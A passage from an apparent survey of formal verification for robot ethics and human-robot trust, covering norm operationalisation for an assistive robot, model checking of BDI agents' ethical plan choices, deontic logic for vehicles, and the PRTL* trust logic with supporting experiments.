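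Other lists have the same problem. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) sort the qualities in the literature into eight categories and include being understandable in two of them, "regulatability" and "ethical". They also find that standards for fairness, among other qualities, still need work. Without agreed definitions, two teams can both report that they have verified a robot's transparency after checking quite different formulas, so a reader has to look at the formulas to know what was verified.

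### Four translations and their proxies

Researchers have tried four main ways to express human values in a form a machine can check. For ethical choice, they rank the possible outcomes and check that the robot never picks a worse one when a better one is available. For trust, they extend temporal logic with operators for mental attitudes, such as what a person believes about a robot. For social and legal norms, they write rules of the form "when this happens, do that", with exceptions. For transparency, they require that certain people know, or can find out, certain facts about the robot.

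None of these translations can use a word like "autonomy" directly, so somebody has to choose a proxy, something concrete that the robot can detect or act on. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this, using an assistive robot called ALMI as an example. ALMI supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, for instance by helping them cook pasta or calling for help after a fall.

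The process starts from a principle, here respect for human autonomy. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, users and others then choose the person's assent as a proxy for it. Next they link the proxy to a robot capability, speech recognition, which gives a yes-or-no fact called "humanAssents". Finally, they write a rule that ALMI must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting somebody on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

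A model checker can handle this rule, but the rule leaves out much of what autonomy means. If "humanAssents" becomes true only when the robot hears the person agree, an unconscious person counts as not assenting, and the rule forbids the robot to call. After four minutes, the rule neither forbids nor requires a call, so the robot may override a clear refusal or leave an unconscious person on the floor. The rule also doesn't account for whether the person understands the risk, which matters for users with cognitive impairments. Separating "refuses" from "does not answer" would fix the worst of these problems. The others would need further proxies, which would also have gaps.

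Asking the user is another common proxy for autonomy. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), experts reviewed the rules for a robot that guides people through exercise sessions. One rule was too simple for cases where the room is too warm but the user wants the door closed for privacy. The refined rule has the robot ask what the user prefers before it acts. This leaves the choice with the user, but asking about everything would be tiresome, and the designers still decide which questions the robot asks.

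### Can a formula capture a value?

Some critics doubt that this approach can work. Raja Chatila told the 2019 seminar that computational systems cannot make ethical decisions, because ethical discernment is more than computation. At the same seminar, Thomas Powers proposed a more modest approach called "coded ethics", in which engineers build into the machine moral rules that people already accept in a particular setting. The machine needs no discernment because people have exercised it in advance, though they can do so only for situations they foresee.

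Accepted rules also vary from one setting to another. Farrell and colleagues describe "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as a property that is difficult even to define. Andrea Aler Tubella's approach, also presented at the seminar, translates each value into verifiable norms for a specific context, then monitors whether the system's inputs and outputs comply with them. People can inspect and dispute the translation, but somebody has to redo it for every new context.

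People in the same context may also disagree. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) notes that privacy can conflict with accountability, and efficiency with equity. The paper's main criticism is about who takes part. Public trust depends on whether people see a system as fair, transparent and accountable, and on whether they can contest its decisions. But verification produces documents that only experts can read, so a system may be certified without addressing any of the public's concerns. Salehi Fathabadi calls this "certification theatre".

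The proposed remedy is participatory verification, in which the people affected by a system help to define acceptable behaviour, challenge assumptions, settle trade-offs and interpret the results. The specifications would also change, with one example requiring that every routing decision about a driverless car come with a comprehensible explanation and that the user be able to override it. A model checker can readily determine whether an override always takes effect, but comprehensibility is much harder to check because the formula means little until somebody has tested explanations on users.

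Another formula requires people's trust to adjust when they get new evidence about the system. This is more sensible than requiring trust to stay high, but engineers don't control how people react, so they can check the formula only on a model of those reactions. Salehi Fathabadi also wants to give each party a share of the responsibility for an outcome, with shares that add up to 1. If an accident needed two failures at once, any split between them is a convention that people would have to agree on. The proposal is a set of illustrations without an implementation, and a few representatives might have to speak for millions of users. The gap it criticizes is still real, since a proof gives people no way to contest a decision.

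In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi attributes part of this gap to safety and trust researchers seldom working together. Safety researchers produce proofs that a hospital administrator cannot interpret, while trust researchers know how people come to rely on machines but rarely connect this to the guarantees that a surgical robot needs. Salehi Fathabadi suggests calling an action trustworthy if it is explainable to the user, predictable in the task and safe under the given constraints, and defining each of these properties by behaviours that experiments have linked to trust. However, a behaviour can raise trust without justifying it. If a confident voice makes people trust a robot that is often wrong, a definition based on such experiments could encourage overtrust.

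### Conflicts that prose hides

The best reply to these objections is that formalising a value exposes problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The second exception should override the first, so the robot should open the curtains for a highly distressed user who asks, even if the user is undressed.

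Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or". With two exceptions, this can produce either of two formulas:

- open ∨ undressed ∨ distressed
- (open ∨ undressed) ∧ (open ∨ distressed)

The first formula lets the robot keep the curtains closed if the user is undressed or distressed, and the second only if the user is both. Both therefore allow closed curtains when the user is undressed and distressed, which is when the robot should open them. People could easily have agreed to the English sentence while understanding it differently. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* avoids the ambiguity by rewriting the rule as a series of if-then-else cases.

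Rules that each seem reasonable alone can also conflict. Besides the rule about falls, ALMI has one that requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose somebody falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute after the fall, but the rule about falls forbids it to call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues show that the model checker FDR can detect this conflict by analysing the two rules together.

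One suggestion is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to report a fire. However, this also weakens the refusal of anyone who falls when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict without weakening those refusals. People still have to decide how much a refusal should count, but the tool gives them a specific case to discuss. Values that nobody in the discussion represents will still go unnoticed.

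Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that people who write a formal model must also state their assumptions about people, which others can then challenge. Stakeholders may find no set of rules and capabilities that they can all accept. Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping development as a valid outcome in that case, because current technology cannot provide a robot that meets people's expectations.

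## Checking ethical choices in a robot's decision program

Once people have ranked the harms a robot should avoid, a programmer has to write its decision program to follow that ranking, and a model checker can then check the program itself. This is easiest if a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, because it stores its reasons in a form that a tool can read. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends designing robots this way so that engineers can verify the robots' choices.

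### How a BDI agent chooses a plan

A BDI agent's beliefs are the facts it has stored about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, each with a list of steps still to carry out. The programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body (the steps to take). For example, an agent that flies a pilotless aircraft might have this plan:

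- **Trigger:** the agent gets the goal of avoiding a collision.
- **Guard:** it believes that it is in the avoidance phase of the flight and has no route yet.
- **Body:** request a route that turns right, follow it, and wait to see whether the danger passes.

The agent runs in a cycle. It turns sensor readings into beliefs, finds the plans whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, picks one, adds its body to an intention, and carries out a step. If several plans apply, many agent programs take the first in the list, but the ethical methods below compare the plans.

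The agent sends commands such as "follow this route" to an ordinary control system, which steers the aircraft. Engineers can test this system separately.

### Running the program on every combination of beliefs

AJPF runs the agent on Java PathFinder's backtracking virtual machine. Each time the agent reads its sensors, AJPF supplies one combination of the beliefs they might report and lets the program run until it ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then returns to the last reading and supplies a different combination, until it has tried them all.

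In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives a minimal example with two rules. The robot stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The robot may hold either belief, both or neither, which gives four combinations. The property to check is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Problems are most likely when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because both rules then apply. A program that takes the first applicable rule would fail in this case if the path rule came first.

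AJPF's properties are LTL formulas with five extra operators, for what the agent believes (B), has as a goal, intends, can perceive and did last. Fisher and Dennis used them to check a rule of the air on an aircraft agent with 36 plans:

(B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)

In words, if the agent believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome, and does not believe anyone has told it otherwise, it does not turn right. Every term refers to a belief, so the check needs no model of the aerodrome. The ethical version has the same form. If the agent has chosen a plan that it believes breaks a principle, it believes that every other available plan breaks one at least as serious.

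### Ranked principles and the least bad plan

In a 2013 conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built Ethan, a BDI language for pilotless aircraft. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster developed the method further in a 2016 article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Ethan relies on earlier testing or verification to ensure that normal operation is ethical. The agent compares plans on ethical grounds only when its stored plans have failed or none applies. It then requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks breaking.

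*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the definitions from the 2016 article. Eφ means that φ is an ethical principle in force, so the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of such principles and ≥ ranks them all by how bad it is to break them, with ties allowed. In the 2013 version, each phase of flight has its own policy, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not in the air.

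To compare two plans, the agent first looks at the most serious principle that each one breaks. If these have different ranks, the plan with the less serious one wins. If they tie, the agent compares how many principles each plan breaks at that rank, and then moves down to the next rank. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options, with rank 5 the worst:

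| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-feet rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| field with people in it | people (5), 500-feet rule (2) |
| empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-feet rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because it is the only option that breaks a principle of rank 5. The road and the power-line field tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the power-line field puts objects on the ground at risk and the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

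The comparison ignores how likely or how large a harm is, so a tiny risk to one person counts for more than the certain loss of a power line that supplies a city. Weighing probabilities would require estimates that may not be available in an emergency, but the simpler ranking can lead to choices that few people would accept.

Dennis and colleagues also ran AJPF on a scenario in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The pilotless aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then generates plans to turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. It verified four properties, one per principle, exploring 54 states and taking 21 to 25 seconds for each. Together, these properties mean that if the chosen plan breaks a principle, every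 untried alternative breaks one at least as serious.

This is weaker than requiring the agent to always choose the least bad plan. In the fuel scenario, an agent that landed among the power lines would satisfy the same kind of property, because landing on the road also breaks a principle of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues note that checking further properties of this type can establish that the agent picks the best plan.

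The team also ran a check in which the plans had no fixed content and AJPF tried every combination of broken principles. In another, the team fixed the plans but varied which ones were available. This check showed that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available.

### A robot that simulates each action

Ethan relies on the planner's labels, whereas a consequence engine simulates each action before the robot takes it and predicts who would get hurt. Alan Winfield and colleagues built one for the e-puck, a small mobile robot. In their experiment, the robot drove towards a target while other e-pucks, standing in for people, headed for a hole. The robot normally avoided collisions but could move into a person's path to divert them. It always saved a single person, but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

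Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. The engine scores the severity of each predicted outcome, for example 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. It selects the actions with the lowest total severity for people, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

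One set of checks covered the engine alone, with four unnamed actions to choose from. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person collides or the robot collides. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of predictions. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine sacrifices the robot only if every alternative would also sacrifice the robot or would harm a person.

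In another set of checks, Dennis and colleagues put the robot in a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre and two people, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person, but it proved that people do not fall if the robot has a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. PRISM, run on a model exported from AJPF, calculated that one person never falls and the other falls with probability 0.71875. The team gives no state counts or running times for these checks.

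The engine provably picks the best available action every time, but one of the two people still falls in about 72% of cases. The falls result from the robot's first move, made before anyone is visibly in danger. It goes to a far corner because that is the safe square nearest its target, and from there the hole blocks its way to one of the people. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move will leave it with only bad options. The 72% figure is a poor guide to real e-pucks because the simulated robot can reach any square in a single step.

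### From the grid to physical robots

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applies the approach to two NAO humanoid robots, one standing in for a person. The other robot has an ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that carries them out, and this layer simulates each task. If every task would let the person get too close to danger, the layer adds three points at which the robot could intercept the person. A BDI agent then compares all the tasks, and an "ethical black box" records the agent's beliefs and reasoning for later inspection.

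The agent follows Asimov's laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are simple and well known, not because they are adequate. It first compares how far each task keeps the person from danger, then how well it obeys the person's order, then how safe it keeps the robot. It ignores small differences if both tasks are good enough. In one trial, the person ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object, then walked towards the object too. The robot intercepted the person before obeying the order. It had misjudged the walking times and arrived from the side, but it replanned about once a second and got there in time.

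The model checking was much slower than for the aircraft:

| Tasks to compare | Assumption about preferences | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 s |
| 3 | none | unknown | stopped after a week |
| 3 | no circular preferences | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The assumption in the last row came from a failed check. The team tried to prove that the agent always ends up choosing a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. If the preferences are circular, such as task 1 over task 2, task 2 over task 3 and task 3 over task 1, the agent chooses nothing. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances cannot produce such a circle, and suggest a runtime monitor to check assumptions of this kind.

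The longest check covers only three tasks, whereas the robot in the trials sometimes compared five. The result probably holds for five, because the agent compares tasks in pairs, but the model checking did not establish this. AJPF also checked an automatic translation of the robot's Python program into Java data structures, so the team lost the advantage of verifying the code the robot runs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) avoids the translation by using Gwendolen, the agent language on which Ethan is based. AJPF can check a Gwendolen program directly, and because it does this before deployment, the check does not slow the robot.

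### Right reasons and wrong results

Fisher and Dennis state that these proofs cover what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, not its effect on the world. Bremner and colleagues say that one cannot show that a robot always does the right thing, but can show that it acts "for the right reasons". The reasons also matter to regulators. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, contrast a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The first car needs better information, and the second raises a question about the rules.

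But a proof about an agent's reasons does not show that its beliefs are true. If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, Ethan lands there and every verified property still holds. The usual reply, which Fisher also gives, is to verify the agent formally and to test or simulate everything else. This is sensible, but it relies on those tests to catch much of the danger. In the aircraft study, programmers wrote the planner's answers by hand, so the study did not measure how reliable a real planner's labels would be.

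The ranking can also be wrong. In another of Ethan's scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left over the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. With the ranks given in the paper's text, it turns left. The code printed in the same paper lists the ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent using those ranks with the published comparison rule would continue towards the manned aircraft, and the check that it chose the least bad plan would still pass.

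Such errors can be much harder to spot. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which permits some actions with both good and bad effects but forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The programmers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People needed light to find their way out, so the home treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. Each value looked reasonable, so the home's future residents could easily have approved them all.

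Dennis and Fisher propose checking the program on scenarios with an agreed answer, such as "the home always evacuates people if there is a fire, day or night". This tests whether the rules are right as well as whether the program follows them. It would have caught the smart home's mistake, but it cannot catch mistakes in scenarios that nobody thinks of. They also suggest that a robot that learns its users' values could rerun standard scenarios whenever those values change. The scenarios would have to be small, since comparing three tasks took Bremner's team about three days.

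Finally, "no better plan was available" means only that the agent's list did not contain one. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their simple method of generating plans is unlikely to find the best one, and propose using machine learning to search more widely. A wider search could improve the options without affecting the proof about choosing among them. New situations are harder to handle, because Ethan needs a policy for each context. If two contexts overlap, their policies may not establish which of two principles matters more. The aircraft team proposed that a separate agent for each context could define for the aircraft what counts as breaking a principle there, but left this to future work.

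### What a vehicle ought to do

In all these systems, people write the priorities into the program and temporal logic describes how the program behaves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that obligations need their own logic, called a deontic logic. If "the car ought to make p true" meant G p ("p is always true"), every obligation would be fulfilled automatically, because G p implies p. We then couldn't reason about what a car should do after failing in a duty.

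They use a logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism, developed by the philosopher John Horty. It assigns a value to each possible future and treats an action as the set of futures that remain possible after it. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and better in some case. A car ought to ensure A if every action that no other action dominates guarantees A. Suppose another driver may or may not give way, with these invented values:

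| Car's action | Other driver gives way | Other driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 5 | 5 |
| continue | 8 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other, so the car is not obliged to brake, even if 0 stands for a crash. If continuing were worth only 5 when the other driver gives way, braking would dominate and the car would be obliged to brake. The obligations depend on the chosen values, just as Ethan's decisions depend on its ranks.

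Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expressed part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, in this logic and showed that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. They also built the first model checker for the logic and tried it on a highway-driving controller from earlier research. Their tool determines whether a controller has a given obligation, which it might still fail to meet, while AJPF determines whether a program chooses as its policy requires. The deontic approach is therefore better suited to finding faults in the rules, and AJPF to finding faults in how a program follows them.

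More recent work combines obligations with time. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a deontic temporal logic by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem proving to evaluate it on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It also cites Ghosh and Smith, who handle changing surroundings and several agents at once and use a pilotless aircraft as their example. *Formal Raising* itself proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, using an adjustable order of priorities to settle conflicts and explaining each resolution.

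## Expressing trust between people and robots as a formula

People may trust a robot too much or too little, even if its program follows every ethical priority its designers chose. Their trust depends on what they believe about the robot, so a formula about trust has to refer to their beliefs as well as to the robot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues designed a logic for this called PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic). A short version appeared in 2017 and the full one in 2019. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions*, an overview of the logic, gives the example of one agent having 99% trust in another's ability or willingness to perform a task.

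### Competence, disposition and dependence

PRTL* builds on a theory of social trust that Falcone and Castelfranchi published in 2001. In this theory, trusting another agent to achieve a particular goal means holding certain beliefs about that agent. Competence trust is the belief that the agent can achieve the goal, and disposition trust is the belief that it is willing to. A nurse may be sure that a hospital cart can carry medicine to the ward but doubt that it will while a more urgent job is waiting.

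The decision to rely on the cart also involves a belief called dependence. Dependence is strong if the nurse needs the cart and weak if she is only better off using it than walking. Earlier logicians had also formalised the theory, but according to Huang and colleagues, none measured trust in numbers or considered automatic verification.

### Adding mental states to a game

The underlying model is a stochastic game whose players, or agents, are people and robots. Each agent has a mental state with any number of goals and exactly one intention. Goals are fairly stable attitudes, such as being cautious. An intention is a commitment to a way of acting, so each one comes with a strategy for choosing actions. A run of the model can therefore contain changes of mind as well as physical actions. An agent's *legal* intentions are those it could adopt in the current state, while its *possible* intentions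 are those it might really adopt, given its goals and beliefs. This distinction is later used to separate ability from willingness.

Agents see each other's actions but generally not each other's mental states. Each agent A therefore has preference functions, which give the prior probability it assigns to another agent B adopting each goal or intention. These probabilities may reflect past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and can differ between agents. If A knows nothing about B, the modeller can make all the options equally likely.

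The preference functions and the probabilities of physical events together determine how likely each history of the game is from A's point of view. A's belief in a history is the history's conditional probability given everything A has observed, so A updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model assumes that agents remember all their observations.

### From beliefs to trust

Let ψ be the task, such as "the medicine arrives". A's trust in B then has these values:

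competence trust = Σ<sub>h</sub> b<sub>A</sub>(h) · max<sub>x legal</sub> Pr(ψ | h, x)

disposition trust = Σ<sub>h</sub> b<sub>A</sub>(h) · min<sub>x possible</sub> Pr(ψ | h, x)

The sum averages over the histories h that fit A's observations, weighting each by b<sub>A</sub>(h), A's belief in h. Pr(ψ | h, x) is the probability that the task succeeds if B adopts intention x after h. For competence, A assumes that B adopts the best intention it could after each history, and for disposition, the worst intention it might really adopt.

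The formula CT<sub>A,B</sub>≥q[ψ] is true if A's competence trust is at least q, and DT<sub>A,B</sub>≥q[ψ] is true if A's disposition trust is at least q. For "at most" bounds, the maximum and minimum swap. These definitions assume that an agent's mental state fully determines its actions. Without that assumption, Pr becomes the highest probability that A can guarantee regardless of what the other agents do.

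Taking the minimum makes disposition trust extremely conservative. Suppose B adopts a helpful intention with probability 0.99 and otherwise intends to do nothing. Because B might do nothing, A's disposition trust is 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give each agent few possible intentions at a time, ideally one.

Strong dependence combines these operators. The nurse strongly depends on the cart if she does not believe the medicine will arrive with the required probability, but believes it would if the cart adopted the right intention. She also strongly depends on it if she believes the cart could spoil a delivery that would otherwise succeed. Weak dependence compares what she expects from the cart's choices with the best she could achieve by changing her own. Engineers can also nest the operators, for example to require that a robot believe with probability at least 0.7 that the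 nurse's trust in it is at least 0.5.

### The trust game

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a game from economics. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, so that each has 20, or keeps everything. If both care only about money, Bob would keep everything, so Alice never invests, although both would gain if she invested and he shared. Experiments with people have not confirmed this prediction.

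In the model, Alice is either passive, in which case she invests with probability 0.3, or active, in which case she invests with probability 0.9. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist, who always keeps the money. An investor shares if his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7. Bob's prior is 1/3 for passive and 2/3 for active, which is slightly too low. If he then sees her invest, Bayes' rule gives

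P(active | invests) = (2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7,

which leaves 1/7 for passive. Since 6/7 is about 0.86, an investor-minded Bob shares. He would do so with any prior above 7/16, so in this case the verdict does not depend on the exact prior.

Suppose Alice has just invested and considers both types of Bob equally likely. The task ψ is X share, meaning that Bob shares in the next step.

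| Alice's attitude | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| belief that Bob will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Both types could legally decide to share, so Alice's competence trust is 1. Her disposition trust is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so DT<sub>Alice,Bob</sub>≥0.5[X share] is true, but it would be false with a bound of 0.6.

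Her belief is lower because her preference function gives an investor only a 3/4 chance of sharing. Disposition trust instead uses the intention that Bob would really adopt, which Alice cannot observe. Huang and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative based on her own expectations, which would give 3/8 here. The choice of definition could change her decision. At a probability of 1/2, investing leaves her with 10 dollars on average, the same as not investing, but at 3/8 it leaves her with only 7.50.

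None of these numbers shows that Bob deserves to be trusted. If he is in fact an opportunist, Alice's disposition trust is still 1/2, and he keeps her money.

An engineer could still use the logic to look for overtrust by comparing trust with the real probability of success. For a driver and an automated car, DT<sub>driver,car</sub>≥0.99[safe] ∧ ¬P≥0.99[safe] is true when the driver's trust is at least 0.99 but the car's actual probability of a safe trip is below 0.99. However, in PRTL* all agents assign the same probabilities to physical events. They disagree only because they have observed different things or have different priors about each other's goals and intentions. The logic therefore can't represent a driver who overestimates how well the car's camera detects lorries, unless the modeller treats the car's ability as if it were one of its goals. This is a serious limitation because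 misjudged ability is probably the most common reason for overtrusting a machine.

### Why no algorithm can check the full logic

If Alice and Bob play repeatedly and her goal never changes, each investment triples the odds that she is active (0.9/0.3), and each refusal divides them by seven (0.7/0.1). After i investments and r refusals, the odds are 2 × 3ⁱ/7ʳ to 1. No two combinations of i and r give the same value, so Bob can have infinitely many different beliefs. His intentions depend on his beliefs, and Alice's trust depends on his intentions. A search that finishes once states repeat, like the one for the fridge robot, may therefore never finish here.

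Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can perform every check in the full logic, PRTL*. The infinite number of beliefs does not by itself establish this. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word and change state at random after each letter. It is undecidable whether some word makes such an automaton accept with at least a given probability. Huang and colleagues translate this question into a PRTL* check, so an algorithm that could perform every such check would answer it. The result holds even if the formula mentions only one agent's beliefs and no agent's intentions depend on beliefs.

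They therefore restrict the logic in three ways:

| Fragment | Main restrictions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | no "always", "eventually" or "until"; "next" only directly after A, E or P; a fixed depth of nesting for belief and trust | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time |
| PRTL*₁ | a fixed number of belief and trust operators, all for one agent, not nested and not inside P; intentions do not depend on beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
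| PQRTL*₁ | only formulas of the type "whenever ψ is true, the agent will, with a given probability, eventually believe ψ with certainty" (or trust with certainty), where ψ stays true once it is true | polynomial time |

BPRTL* avoids the problem of unbounded history because its formulas can describe only a fixed number of future steps. PRTL*₁ allows statements about the long run, but it requires that, along any run of the model, a belief or trust formula have the same value whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. This is demanding because an agent's beliefs can change while that set stays the same. In the repeated game, Bob's odds change even though he never rules out either type of Alice.

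These restrictions exclude some natural requirements. For example, "with probability at least 0.9, the driver eventually has at least 0.8 trust in the car" belongs to none of the fragments. Huang and colleagues left a model checker for PRTL* to future work and considered BPRTL* the most practical basis for one. Models of people can be unwieldy even without trust operators. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) represents a person and a robot as players who take turns in a stochastic game, and its models for PRISM-games are up to 100,000 lines long.

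### Logics of trust without probabilities

Other logicians define trust without numbers. In *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024), trust follows from two beliefs: (B φ ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ)) → T<sub>φ</sub> ψ, where φ ⇝ ψ means that φ supports ψ. For example, a nurse trusts the cart to deliver safely if they believe that a technician inspected it this morning and that an inspection supports a safe delivery. The support is defeasible, so learning that the cart has since hit a wall can cancel it. The paper also establishes the complexity of model checking for its logic. Unlike PRTL*, the logic makes the reasons for trust explicit, but it cannot express that someone trusts a robot slightly too much.

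*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) treats trust as a relation to data. A belief depends on the data X that an agent has and the data T that the agent trusts. Under one axiom, any belief that relies on no trusted data is true. Another, B<sub>X</sub><sup>T</sup>(B<sub>Y</sub><sup>T</sup> φ → φ), means that an agent who trusts T believes that whatever follows from trusting T is true. This describes overtrust fairly well, because the dashboard alone gives a driver who relies on it completely no reason to doubt it.

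*A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) distinguishes formal work that gives artificial agents attitudes of trust, work that assesses whether agents are trustworthy, and work that studies how trust interacts with knowledge and communication. PRTL* mostly belongs to the last group. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, come closer to assessing trustworthiness. They argue that engineers should verify trust from what an agent can currently do in a specific context, instead of inferring it from past behaviour. They model three concepts of trust in Event-B, a method that starts from an abstract model and adds detail in steps. This approach suits a robot whose abilities engineers know, but it does not show how much users will trust the robot.

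### Measuring trust instead of assuming it

The result of a PRTL* check depends on the preference functions, and in the trust game these are invented. For a real robot, somebody would have to estimate them from data. Huang and colleagues mention trust sensors as one possible source, citing a study that classified people's trust in machines from brain activity and skin response.

Most researchers simply ask people. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, collected usable data from 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table. Before each attempt, the person could let the robot continue or intervene and move the object themselves. An intervention scored nothing, and the other scores were:

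| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| water bottle (three of them) | 1 | 0 |
| can of fish | 2 | −4 |
| wine glass | 3 | −9 |

A person who wants the highest average score should therefore let the robot take the glass only if its chance of success is above 75%. After each attempt, participants answered four questions about their trust, and the team averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell further if trust had been high before the failure. A model in which interventions depended on trust predicted them slightly better than one that ignored trust, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40. The trust-based model has more parameters, which may account for some of this difference.

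These results broadly agree with PRTL*, since successes raise trust and failures lower it. The effect of order is harder to reconcile with PRTL*. In the repeated trust game, the odds depend on how many times Alice invested and refused, but not on the order. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which early robot failures reduced trust far more than later ones, and in their own data a success raised trust more if it came early. Huang and colleagues propose letting agents forget old observations, which would also make the logic decidable. But forgetting gives recent events more weight, so it would not explain why early events affect trust more.

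Estimates from one group of people may also not apply to another. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a model with hidden states for low and high trust, fitted to data from 16 people, with three others excluded. In the fitted model, a participant starts with low trust with probability 0.94. The paper suggests that the participants' age (median 35) or the failures they saw in practice trials may explain this. If the practice trials are the reason, the figure reflects the experiment more than people's usual attitude to delivery robots.

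### Planning around the user's trust

A robot can use such a model to choose its actions. Chen and colleagues built a partially observable Markov decision process in which the person's trust is hidden and the robot infers it from whether the person intervenes. They compared this robot with one that ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and another with 20 people and a real robot arm. In both experiments, the robot succeeded at everything it attempted.

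The robot without the trust model started with the wine glass because it was worth the most, and many people stopped it. The robot with the trust model moved the bottles first, then the riskier objects. In the online experiment, this reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With the real arm, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Teams using the trust model scored significantly higher in both experiments. Trust was justified here because the robot could handle the glass.

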